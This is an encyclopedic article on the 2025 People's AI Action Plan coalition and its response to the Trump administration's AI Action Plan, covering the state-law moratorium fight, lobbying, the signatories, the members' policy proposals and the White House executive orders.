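# The People's AI Action Plan: the 2025 civil-society answer to the Trump administration's AI policy

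## How the coalition formed and who joined it, January to July 2025

The People's AI Action Plan consisted of a short joint statement on artificial intelligence policy and the website that carried it. More than 90 US labor, civil-rights, consumer, environmental and technology groups issued it on 22 July 2025, timing it for the day before the Trump administration released its national strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". The statement was only a few sentences long and left policy details to the individual signatories.

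### The executive order and the lobbying around it

The White House plan began with an executive order. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order, which had set safeguards for developing and using the technology. On 23 January he signed a replacement that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the president's science adviser, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan to that end. The science adviser was Michael Kratsios, a former executive of the AI company Scale AI, and the special advisor was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host.

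The science office that Kratsios directs received more than 10,000 public comments by the 15 March deadline, according to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, later counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organizations. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of them worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work. The organizations split over regulation, some backing the administration's focus on innovation and others pressing for stronger federal safeguards.

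Critics of the industry could therefore submit their views. The coalition complained about who had influence with the officials writing the plan. The AI Now Institute, the research group that helped bring the coalition together, described the companies' submissions in its launch release as a "wishlist" addressed to officials who themselves came from technology and investment.

OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give companies relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures that year. It conceded in a footnote that overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, would take an act of Congress. Meyer (2025) reported in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that Google also wanted preemption. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all asked for faster permits for power lines. Anthropic and Google disagreed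 about chip exports. Anthropic wanted tighter limits, while Google objected to the existing rule as a burden on US cloud providers. Anthropic also wanted government bodies to have a strong role in testing models for security risks.

*As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, Minkin's analysis of federal lobbying reports for the nonprofit Issue One, found that eight technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, or about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session. Meta spent $13.8 million, its highest first-half total on record, and Alphabet, the parent of Google, spent $7.8 million. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $1.6 million, nearly five times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, up 44 percent. These figures cover everything the companies lobbied on, not just AI. ByteDance, for instance, spent $5.4 million while it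 faced a law requiring it to sell TikTok.

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, which signed the People's AI Action Plan, found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The threshold was low, since one mention of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers in a filing was enough. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups together accounted for the other 18 percent.

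### The state-law moratorium

By the time of the launch, many of the signatories had spent two months fighting a single provision of a budget bill. In May 2025 Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, added section 43201(c) to the House version of Trump's tax and spending package, according to Common Dreams' *140+ Groups Oppose House GOP's Sweeping Ban on State AI Regulation*. The section would have stopped states and localities from enforcing existing or future AI laws for ten years, without putting any federal rules in their place.

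Republicans were moving the package through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but allows only provisions that affect the federal budget. To meet that test, the moratorium's Senate supporters tied it to federal broadband money, which states would receive only if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. The measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and Kratsios and Sacks both backed it.

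Opponents organized mainly by open letter:

- On 19 May more than 140 organizations asked House leaders to reject the provision, in a letter that Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) made public. Demand Progress is a progressive advocacy group whose Education Fund later joined the coalition.
- On 21 May Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children and technology, announced a separate letter from 77 groups. On the same day Amba Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, testified against the ban before a House committee, as the AI Now Institute records.
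- In June more than 50 civil-rights organizations, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, wrote to senators, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). Color Of Change and Public Citizen, both later signatories of the People's AI Action Plan, were among them.
- Demand Progress then gathered more than 140 organizations again, this time against the broadband version. Demand Progress' *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* gives the group's verdict in its title.

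Resistance on the right mattered at least as much. PBS reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against the measure, as did a group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the measure's effect on state laws that protected children and musicians. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, she and the moratorium's sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, negotiated a compromise that would have cut the term from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. By then, the restriction applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding (The Markup, 2025).

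Blackburn abandoned the deal during the final night of voting. She said the language could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it (Hendrix 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Trump signed the package on 4 July without the moratorium.

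The margin is a poor measure of how strongly senators felt, because once the compromise had failed, Cruz himself urged the chamber to remove the provision and voted with the majority. The future signatories also can't claim sole credit for the result, since Blackburn and the governors contributed to it. Still, they had been on the winning side of a specific question against the largest technology companies and the president's own advisers.

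They also had reason to expect another attempt at a moratorium. Kratsios and Sacks, who had supported the first, were two of the three officials responsible for the action plan due later that month, and Cruz had already raised the possibility of separate legislation. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen argued in the coalition's launch release that the public's message in the Senate vote was "no more handouts". Sarah Myers West, who runs AI Now with Kak, said on 23 July that without significant pushback the moratorium could be back in Congress by the fall.

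### The AI Now Institute and its argument

The closest thing to a rationale for the coalition is in the 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a New York research institute that has long criticized the power of large technology companies. AI Now objected that people who predict doom from AI and people who predict utopia both treat the technology's advance as inevitable and society as passive. It held instead that "this is a fight about power, not progress". On this view, the course of AI depends on decisions by identifiable companies and officials, which people with enough organized strength can contest.

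AI Now argued that the best-known warnings about AI, which concerned either technical bias or threats to human existence, seemed remote from most people's material lives. It therefore urged advocates to take up issues that people already felt in their bills, wages and surroundings. The report identified three opportunities for this: the Trump administration's cuts to government agencies in the name of efficiency, the spread of data centers, and companies' use of AI to set individual prices and pay. For each, AI Now recommended working with movements that had experience in the area, such as public-sector unions and environmental-justice groups. In an interview excerpted on the institute's site, Kak said that it had concentrated on government policy but had concluded that such efforts would fail unless people built power from below.

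The coalition's membership fits that strategy closely. The report singled out two local groups for their work on data centers, and both signed the People's AI Action Plan. Citizens Action Coalition in Indiana had called in October 2024 for a temporary halt to building the largest data centers. Memphis Community Against Pollution in Tennessee was fighting the health effects of a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI had built near historically Black neighborhoods. The Memphis group's director, KeShaun Pearson, was one of five people quoted in the launch release. It is reasonable to read the coalition as an attempt to carry out the report's advice, though AI Now has not described it in quite those terms.

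Accounts of the AI Now Institute's formal role vary slightly. O'Brien and Swenson (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, that AI Now "helped lead the effort". A news story that the institute reposted says it "helped organize the statement". Myers West told Hendrix (2025), in *Considering Trump’s AI Plan and the Future It Portends*, that AI Now and other organizations had "co-convened" the group. All three descriptions imply that AI Now had partners, but the release does not identify them. Public Citizen published the same release on its own site, which suggests it played a larger part than most members, but it is not publicly known who drafted the statement or how much the signatories changed it.

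### Who signed

The list AI Now published on 22 July has 88 names. The table groups a selection of them by type, though some would fit in more than one row.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unions | Service Employees International Union (SEIU), AFT (teachers and other public employees), American Association of University Professors, Writers Guild of America East |
| Worker advocacy | National Employment Law Project, Towards Justice, Working Partnerships USA |
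| Civil and disability rights | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Color Of Change, National Organization for Women, New Disabled South |
| Consumer and antitrust | Public Citizen, Consumer Federation of America, Open Markets Institute, American Economic Liberties Project |
| Digital rights | Electronic Privacy Information Center, Center for Democracy & Technology, Fight for the Future |
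| National environmental groups | Friends of the Earth, Center for Biological Diversity, Climate Justice Alliance |
| State and local groups | Memphis Community Against Pollution, Citizens Action Coalition, Just Transition Northwest Indiana |
| Technology workers | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, Tech Workers Coalition, Collective Action in Tech |
| Research institutes | AI Now Institute, Data & Society, Distributed AI Research Institute |
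| Investors, parents and faith groups | Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, Mothers Against Media Addiction, United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry |

Roughly a third of the 88 signatories work mainly on technology. The rest came to AI from other concerns, which supports the coalition's claim to breadth. But the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many people they represent. SEIU, one of the largest unions in the country, counts the same as Blood in the Machine, a newsletter. The four unions probably account for most of the individual members the coalition could claim to represent.

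Published totals for the coalition range from more than 80 to more than 130 organizations. AI Now announced "90+" in its release. O'Brien and Swenson gave 95 in an early version of their report and "more than 100" in a later version in Fortune (2025). Myers West also gave "more than 100" on 23 July, as did Kerr (2025) two days later in *The real winners from Trump’s ‘AI action plan’?*. Jones (2025), in *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump’s AI agenda*, gave "more than 80". Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *People's AI Action Plan*, last modified in March 2026, lists "130+". Most likely, groups kept signing after AI Now had fixed the list for its release, and Jones worked from that list.

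The list was also incomplete when it was released. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) announced on 22 July that the think tank's Open Technology Institute had signed, but the institute is not among the 88 organizations listed. National Nurses United is also missing, even though the same release quotes its president, Cathy Kennedy, supporting the plan. Common Dreams counted the union among the coalition members whose campaigns the website featured, so the omission is more likely a clerical error than a refusal to sign. Adding both would bring the total to 90.

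The absences of the AFL-CIO and the building trades unions look less accidental. The AFL-CIO, the federation to which the AFT and the Writers Guild of America East belong, also objected to the White House plan. In an email to supporters later that summer, it called the plan "a massive giveaway to Big Tech" and promoted its own principles, which focused on how employers could work with unions when they introduce AI. Members of the building trades unions stand to gain from the construction of data centers, which several signatories were trying to stop or slow. Ryan Gerety, director of the Athena Coalition, another signatory, acknowledged the appeal of these projects in the conversation with Hendrix. She said a finished data center might employ 20 people, but building it creates construction jobs, and local officials often need the revenue.

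The unions that supported the statement differed in their approach to AI. In 2025, the AFT partnered with AI companies to train teachers to use the technology. National Nurses United had taken a harder line for years. Kennedy told Tech Policy Press that the union's early opposition grew out of its long fight against algorithmic tools that hospitals presented as answers to nursing shortages. Both unions could support a short statement against letting the industry write the rules, but they would have found it harder to agree on a detailed position on AI in classrooms and hospitals.

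None of the 88 organizations is devoted mainly to catastrophic risk from AI, the danger that advanced systems cause disasters on a very large scale. The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known groups working on that risk, had sent its own submission to the White House in March. AI Now's view that talk of existential risk distracts from people's material lives may be one reason, but it is not publicly known whether the conveners approached any such group. The division did not always last, as the AFT and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate, according to the newspaper Dawn.

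## What the statement of 22 July 2025 said and asked for

The signatories agreed on three short paragraphs, which the organizers called the coalition's mission. They wrote that American AI "must deliver first and foremost for the American people", and that the country could not let technology and oil lobbyists write the rules for AI and the economy. Oil companies have a stake in AI policy because data centers use a great deal of electricity, some of it from gas. The signatories argued that rules written by lobbyists would come at the expense of freedom and equality, the well-being of workers and families, and clean air and water.

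The second paragraph lists what people need: "good, stable jobs", functioning public institutions, online spaces safe for children, and clean, affordable and reliable energy. It also lists what the economy needs: innovation, fair competition and relief from technology monopolies. The third paragraph gives the plan's four aims: public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all.

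The coalition did not define these aims. Most match something in the list of needs, but "security for all" is harder to interpret. The mission contains nothing on defense, cyberattacks or dangerous AI systems, so the phrase probably refers to people's livelihoods and personal safety. OpenAI or the White House could have endorsed the four aims on their own, but the sentence about lobbyists made the statement a challenge to both.

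### Harms and the right to refuse

The AI Now Institute's launch release added a longer background section, which contains the coalition's most specific demand and most of its accusations. It is unclear whether every signatory approved this section.

The organizers wrote that companies had spent years pushing unsafe AI into schools, workplaces, hospitals and children's screens. They added that AI systems were "overwhelmingly" deployed in coercive, high-stakes settings such as immigration and policing, where people's rights are "routinely violated". They gave no evidence for this, and "overwhelmingly" is hard to accept because so much AI use is ordinary office work and web searches. The point is easier to defend as a claim about choice, since a person facing deportation or arrest can't opt out of the software that officials use, and a patient or schoolchild often can't either.

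The organizers' main demand was therefore that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected by AI "must drive the decision-making processes" on where and how institutions use it. That includes deciding that "some AI technologies are never used at all". This goes well beyond consultation, but the organizers did not explain how these groups would make decisions, or who would prevail if teachers wanted a product and parents did not.

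The AI Now Institute's 2025 report proposed councils of affected people, with a say in whether an organization uses an AI system at all and a right to override the system's decisions. The report also described a milder arrangement already in place in Pennsylvania, where a local branch of the Service Employees International Union had negotiated a worker board with Governor Josh Shapiro to oversee the state government's use of generative AI.

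The people quoted at the launch differed in how much AI they would accept. Cathy Kennedy of National Nurses United objected to hospitals using patients as "guinea pigs" for untested products, but said nurses supported AI that helped them care for patients. KeShaun Pearson, whose Memphis group was fighting xAI's data center, was harsher, saying that true progress did not depend on "the continued extraction of life from historically oppressed communities".

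Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of AI Now accused industry of writing the government's policy. They described the White House plan as the work of "Big Tech interests" who wanted AI that is "used on us, not by us". They said this the day before the plan came out, so the accusation rested on circumstantial evidence, such as the companies' submissions and press reports that the administration would use the plan to celebrate the industry's expansion. That is good evidence of access and influence, but it does not establish who wrote the plan.

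The coalition did not name a bill to pass, an agency that should act, a technical standard or a deadline. The organizers said that "the concrete pathways for this vision will live in the collective work" of the members and would differ by issue and sector. ConsumerAffairs said the plan demanded transparency, and a signatory said much the same in Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan*, but the word "transparency" does not appear in the mission.

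### The argument about innovation

The organizers accused Trump of creating "a false choice between safety and innovation" with his January executive order, and the mission calls for "robust innovation". Other signatories had made similar arguments that year. The digital-rights group Public Knowledge accepted the language of an AI race in *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan*, but wrote that winning mattered only "if the American people are the winners". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the White House in its comment on the plan that a fairer market would produce an AI industry that "leads the world".

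The reasoning is that law and market structure influence what companies invent. A company that can profit from software that predicts the lowest wage a worker will accept has a reason to build it, but if the law forbids the practice, the company will invest in something else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, which AI developers rent to train and run their models, and all three also sell AI. A startup that depends on one of them for money and computing power has little reason to build a product that would hurt that company. On this view, weakening the largest companies' control would bring more, and more varied, innovation.

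The AI Now Institute reported that the industry calls this sort of intervention "anti-innovation" and says it would harm the country in an international race. Businesses in Colorado objected that the disclosure rules in the state's 2024 AI law placed an "undue burden" on them. A narrower objection, which should trouble the coalition more, is that regulation may protect the large companies it targets, because they can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and tests over billions of dollars in sales and small companies can't.

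Some signatories agree with part of this. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), which the AI Now Institute wrote with the advocacy group Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warned that regulation based mainly on audits tends to "further empower industry leaders, overburden small businesses" and weaken enforcement. It proposed simple prohibitions, such as a ban on selling emotion-recognition software, which a startup can follow without a compliance department.

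But the same framework calls for extensive testing before release, using drug approval as a guide. Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on research, and regulators approve about one in ten of the drugs that enter clinical trials. The three organizations said AI rules would have to be faster and more flexible, and would vary with the type of system. They did not explain how a small developer would afford the process, so the argument that regulation would help new competitors is incomplete.

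### What the linked proposals would do

The "concrete pathways" are in the linked proposals, most of them written by members before the coalition existed. Five of the proposals show roughly what a full program might have contained.

**Zero Trust AI Governance** is the broadest. It would ban five uses of AI outright:

- emotion recognition, and other attempts to infer a person's psychological state from their body
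- predictive policing
- identifying people remotely by their biometrics, including facial recognition in public places
- social scoring
- fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers

The framework would also prohibit surveillance-based advertising and bar the dominant cloud companies from owning or holding a stake in large commercial AI products. Companies would bear the burden of proof for everything it allowed. Before release, they would have to document foreseeable harms and show that a system worked as advertised, and regulators could demand further tests or changes. After release, they would face yearly civil-rights and privacy assessments, with independent auditors who had full access to the system and its data.

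AI Now extended the list in 2025. It proposed that no one should use AI to deny health insurance claims or replace public school teachers, and that companies that repeatedly broke the law should be barred from selling AI to the government. It also wanted to keep foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, out of nuclear facilities, military uses and other safety-critical settings until they passed traditional engineering safety tests.

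The framework's first principle was to enforce existing law immediately. That made more sense in 2023, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Lina Khan was pursuing technology companies. By 2025, AI Now knew of only two federal agencies with the staff to investigate AI violations, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and both had lost much of it. The coalition's complaint that the administration was "gutting oversight" therefore also applied to the agencies its members would have relied on to enforce the law.

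The nurses' bill of rights covers a single sector in more detail. Hospitals use software to estimate how sick patients are and, from that, how many nurses a shift needs. National Nurses United argues in *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* that these estimates depend on nurses updating records in real time, which they can rarely do, and that the gaps in the data lead to unsafe staffing. The union adds that software often misses signs a nurse would notice, such as the smell of a patient's breath.

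National Nurses United's 2024 bill of rights would require a regulator to approve new technology before hospitals could use it, and developers and hospitals would have to show that it is safe. Patients would have to opt in before a hospital used AI to diagnose or treat them. Nurses could override a system without risking discipline. Unions would bargain over "whether and how" to introduce a technology before management chose one.

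That last provision most clearly puts into practice the coalition's demand that affected people decide, and unions can pursue it without Congress. According to AI Now, nurses at the hospital group Kaiser Permanente stopped the company from introducing a staffing tool that underestimated how sick patients were, and forced it to set up an oversight committee. But such bargaining only helps workers who have a union. The nurses have also sought legislation, and in April 2026 two AI bills sponsored by their California affiliate passed out of committee. Some of their leaders had wanted to go further than the bill of rights. In May 2024 Deborah Burger of National Nurses United called for "an immediate pause" on introducing AI in health care.

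The competition proposal came from the Open Markets Institute and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Open Markets Institute's *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* recommends that governments block mergers and exclusive partnerships between large technology companies and AI startups, and break up companies that control several stages of AI production. Such breakups are known as structural separation. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives examples, including keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. The United States has imposed comparable separations on railroads and banks.

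Open Markets and Mozilla would also require dominant companies to sell computing power and other essential inputs without discriminating between customers, and to make it easier for customers to move their data to a rival. These rules would matter most if a break-up never happened, because a cloud company with no AI products of its own has less reason to disadvantage other developers. The difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic both grew with investment from cloud companies, and it is uncertain who would have paid for their computing if the law had forbidden those deals.

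**The ban on surveillance prices and wages** is the narrowest of the five. These are prices and pay that a company sets for one individual by using personal data to estimate the most a customer will pay or the least a worker will accept. Thirteen organizations, including AI Now Institute and Towards Justice, a legal group for workers, published *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* in February 2025, and seven of them later joined the coalition.

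Their evidence is uneven. They acknowledged that the practice is hard to measure, and some of their most striking examples, such as a shopper who pays more for diapers after searching for a divorce lawyer, are hypothetical. They had firmer evidence of companies varying prices by location, such as Princeton Review, which charged more for test preparation in zip codes with large Asian populations. On wages, they pointed to Uber and Lyft, which use algorithms to set drivers' pay, and to studies that found gig workers earning different amounts for the same work. They argued that wages are the more serious problem because it is usually harder to leave a job than to shop elsewhere.

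The organizations asked states to ban the practice without making victims prove discrimination or market power, since companies rarely disclose how they set prices. Businesses could still offer senior discounts, make cost-of-living adjustments and respond to changes in supply and demand. If a state allowed exceptions, a company would have to prove that it qualified. Both individuals and state attorneys general could sue, and the ban would protect independent contractors, whom most employment law leaves out.

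The authors focused on states because they thought federal enforcement was unlikely in the short term. They were right about the FTC. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Keeping an Eye on Surveillance Pricing and Wage Legislation*, Andrew Ferguson, Trump's chair of the agency, shelved its inquiry into surveillance pricing almost as soon as he took over. Lawmakers introduced bills in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois in 2025. Congress was still considering the subject in August 2026, when Hepner (2026) gave evidence to the Senate Judiciary Committee on pricing that exploits people's needs.

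**The Online Civil Rights Act** is the only one of the five written as a bill. Miller (2024), in *Imagining the Possibilities for an Online Civil Rights Act*, explained that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote it in December 2023 as a model for Congress, which had no general AI legislation of its own. According to the Lawyers' Committee, the civil-rights groups that endorsed it included the NAACP and the National Urban League.

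According to its summary, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023) would ban algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, where a system disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Companies would first check for themselves whether an algorithm could plausibly cause harm. If so, they would have to hire an independent auditor before releasing it, and those using the system would reassess it every year and report to the FTC. People could ask for an explanation in some high-risk cases, and in certain circumstances could appeal a decision or choose a human alternative. The FTC, state officials and individuals could bring cases.

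Two provisions would probably cause the most argument. The first would let developers train an algorithm on someone's personal data only with that person's express consent, which would be very difficult for companies that train models on text collected from across the web. The second, the audit requirement, begins with a company's judgment of its own product. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC had warned against similar self-assessment four months earlier, although their framework also includes independent audits.

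### From regulation to refusal

All five proposals assume that AI will remain in use under stricter rules. Some members reject that assumption, at least for generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and code. Stop Gen AI, which the cybersecurity writer Kim Crawley founded in May 2025 after losing most of her income, opposes the technology altogether and raises money for people who have lost work to it. The American Association of University Professors, another signatory, did not write *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) but has hosted it on its website. In it, educators reject the idea that schools and colleges must inevitably adopt the technology.

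Crawley was disappointed with the coalition she had joined. She told Alvarez and Steiner (2025), in *Workers replaced by AI have a dire warning*, that proposing "counter legislation under a fascist government" would not work, and that the other members had neglected people who could no longer pay for food and rent. She somewhat misjudged the statement, which proposes no legislation. But her criticism shows how little the signatories had to agree on. Her anticapitalist group could sign a text that asks for "robust innovation" because the text did not commit the group to any particular way of achieving it.

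A detailed program would probably have driven away members such as Stop Gen AI, which would have had little interest in yearly audits. A short text also fit the alliance's recent experience, because opponents of the state-law moratorium had needed to agree only that Congress should reject one provision.

The statement was of little use to a sympathetic legislator who wanted to pass new rules. The linked proposals call for action by Congress, state legislatures, competition authorities and hospital managers, and the coalition did not rank them or choose between those that conflict. It took no common position on whether bans are better than audits, or whether Google should have to sell its cloud business, so a senator would have had to ask each member.

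## The White House plan of 23 July 2025 and the first reactions

The signatories had not seen the White House plan when they issued their statement against it, but they knew roughly what to expect. Common Dreams noted that, by launch day, Politico had reported that the administration would cut environmental requirements and speed up permits for data centers. The trade publication Nextgov/FCW had also described three executive orders on infrastructure, exports and "woke" AI by then. Members published their detailed objections on 23 July and in the days after, once they could read the text.

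### What the administration proposed

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump describing "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Kratsios and Sacks wrote the plan with Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Steakin (2025), in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, reported that the plan contains more than 90 federal actions. The plan groups them under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

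The full list begins with deregulation (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, copy in the online archive AGORA). Agencies would revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The administration would also review every investigation the FTC opened under Biden, and seek to change or cancel past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Other actions in the first pillar promote the use of AI. One would require that federal employees have access to language models if their work could benefit. The government would also support open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and research into why AI systems produce their outputs.

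The second pillar concerns construction. The administration wanted to exempt many data-center projects from detailed environmental review, offer federal land for them, keep existing power plants running, and train more electricians and other skilled workers. Under the third pillar, the government would sell American AI to allies and tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. It would also test the most capable models for usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons development. Federally funded research institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

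Most of these were recommendations. Trump put some of them into effect the same day by signing three executive orders.

The first, Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. The Commerce Department was to start a financial support program, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A sponsor could qualify by committing $500 million. Agencies would create new "categorical exclusions", which spare whole types of projects from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The order also presumes that federal aid does not trigger such a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost.

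The export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program in which groups of companies would propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries. The selected groups would get priority access to federal loans, guarantees and investment but would still have to obey export controls.

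*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of "ideological dogmas". A company could satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it. The order covers only government purchases, and Trump wrote in it that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" how private-sector models work.

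### The clause on state funding

For the signatories who had fought the state-law moratorium, the most important sentence in the plan was its recommendation that the federal government should not let AI-related funding go "toward states with burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". The same sentence adds that the government should also not "interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws", so long as the laws are not "unduly restrictive to innovation".

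The clause was meant to work through discretionary grants, which agencies award by their own judgment rather than by a fixed formula. The White House budget office would work with every agency that runs an AI-related grant program so that the agency considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" before making an award. The agency would limit the money if the state's rules might "hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". For example, if a state university wanted a grant to test AI in hospitals and state law delayed such trials, the agency could spend the money elsewhere. Separately, the Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

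Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, called this "a soft moratorium". The policy would not void any state law, and a state that could do without the grants could keep its rules. But the administration did not define "burdensome" or "prudent", or list the grants at stake. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, which is not on the published list of signatories, made that complaint in a statement that Iyer (2025) collected in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. According to Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a signatory, said the policy would leave both states and technology companies in "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty". Most of the clause's force may come from its vagueness, because a legislature that can't tell which bills would cost it money has a reason to drop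 any that look risky.

Some opponents read more into the clause than it contains. Myers West told Hendrix that it might reach federal money unrelated to AI, but both the general sentence and the instruction to agencies refer to AI-related funding. Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress said the industry was forcing the moratorium through "via executive order", but none of the three orders deals with state AI laws. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union made the stronger objection that the president was acting without statutory authority. The clause is open to that challenge, though under the instruction agencies must stay within "applicable law", so they would still have to follow any terms Congress had set for a grant.

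At the launch event, Trump went further than his plan by calling for a "single federal standard" in place of rules from 50 states. Such a standard would take an act of Congress.

### How the two documents compare

| Issue | People's AI Action Plan | White House plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI that serves the American people "first and foremost" | Global dominance in AI |
| Regulation | No specific rules, but lobbyists should not write them | Repeal of rules that hinder AI; review of past FTC cases |
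| State laws | Nothing in the mission; the launch release welcomes the defeat of the state-law moratorium | Less AI-related funding for states with "burdensome" rules |
| Work | "Good, stable jobs"; workers have a deciding role in how employers use AI | Training in AI skills, retraining after layoffs, research on job losses |
| Energy and environment | Clean, affordable energy; clean air and water | Faster permits, federal land, more nuclear and geothermal power |
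| Civil rights | Freedom and equality; objections to AI in policing and immigration | Free speech; no "ideological bias" in models the government buys |
| Competition | Relief from technology monopolies | Easier access to computing for startups and academics; no antitrust measures |
| Evaluation and security | "Security for all", without a definition | Tests for weapons and cyber risks, DNA screening, export controls |

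The White House plan is more specific in every row, as one would expect of a government instructing its own agencies. The linked proposals would be a fairer comparison for level of detail. But the table also shows that the two plans have different aims, which more detail would not change. On work, for instance, the administration assumed that employers would adopt AI and offered to prepare people for it, while the coalition wanted those people to have a say in whether employers adopted it at all.

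The plan matched much of what the coalition had predicted. The administration proposed to weaken oversight, speed up construction and revive part of the moratorium. On 22 July, Kak had told reporters that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children, the White House would reply "But what about China?" (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025, *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' ditches Biden guardrails, 'red tape'*). The plan does defend faster permits and new power supply by comparison with China, and it has no measures for children's safety online. Kak was less accurate about jobs, because the plan has a section on them.

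The Open Markets Institute had expected a plan that put "Big Tech and Big Oil above all else". The data-center order gives that expectation some support, since its list of eligible equipment includes gas turbines and coal equipment, as well as nuclear and geothermal, but not solar panels or wind turbines. CSET found that the plan itself also leaves out solar and wind.

The prediction that the administration would set safety against innovation was less accurate. The plan contains a good deal on safety, including research on how to understand and control AI systems, tests of advanced models, and preparation for AI failures in critical services. Almost all of these measures are research, guidance or cooperation with developers, and the DNA-screening rule is one of the few requirements. The coalition was right that the administration did not want binding rules for AI companies, but wrong to expect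 it to ignore the risks.

The plan's text strengthens the case that companies influenced it. Myers West said it "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms", in a news story excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM*. CSET found that officials had adopted many ideas that prominent respondents submitted, and Engadget concluded that the largest AI companies got nearly everything they asked for except copyright exemptions for training their models.

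The AI companies got almost everything else they had asked for. The plan omits immigration, although Google and many other respondents had stressed that the country needs foreign talent. Google and Anthropic had made opposite requests on chip exports, so officials could not satisfy both. Officials also adopted proposals for interpretability research and support for open models, which some of the coalition's own members wanted.

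### The case for the plan

Sacks argued that AI could "alter the balance of power in the world", according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and that the United States therefore had to lead. The plan links that lead to construction. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid, and that environmental permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build data centers fast enough. The plan also links the lead to exports, because countries that can't buy American AI may buy it from a rival and come to depend on that supplier.

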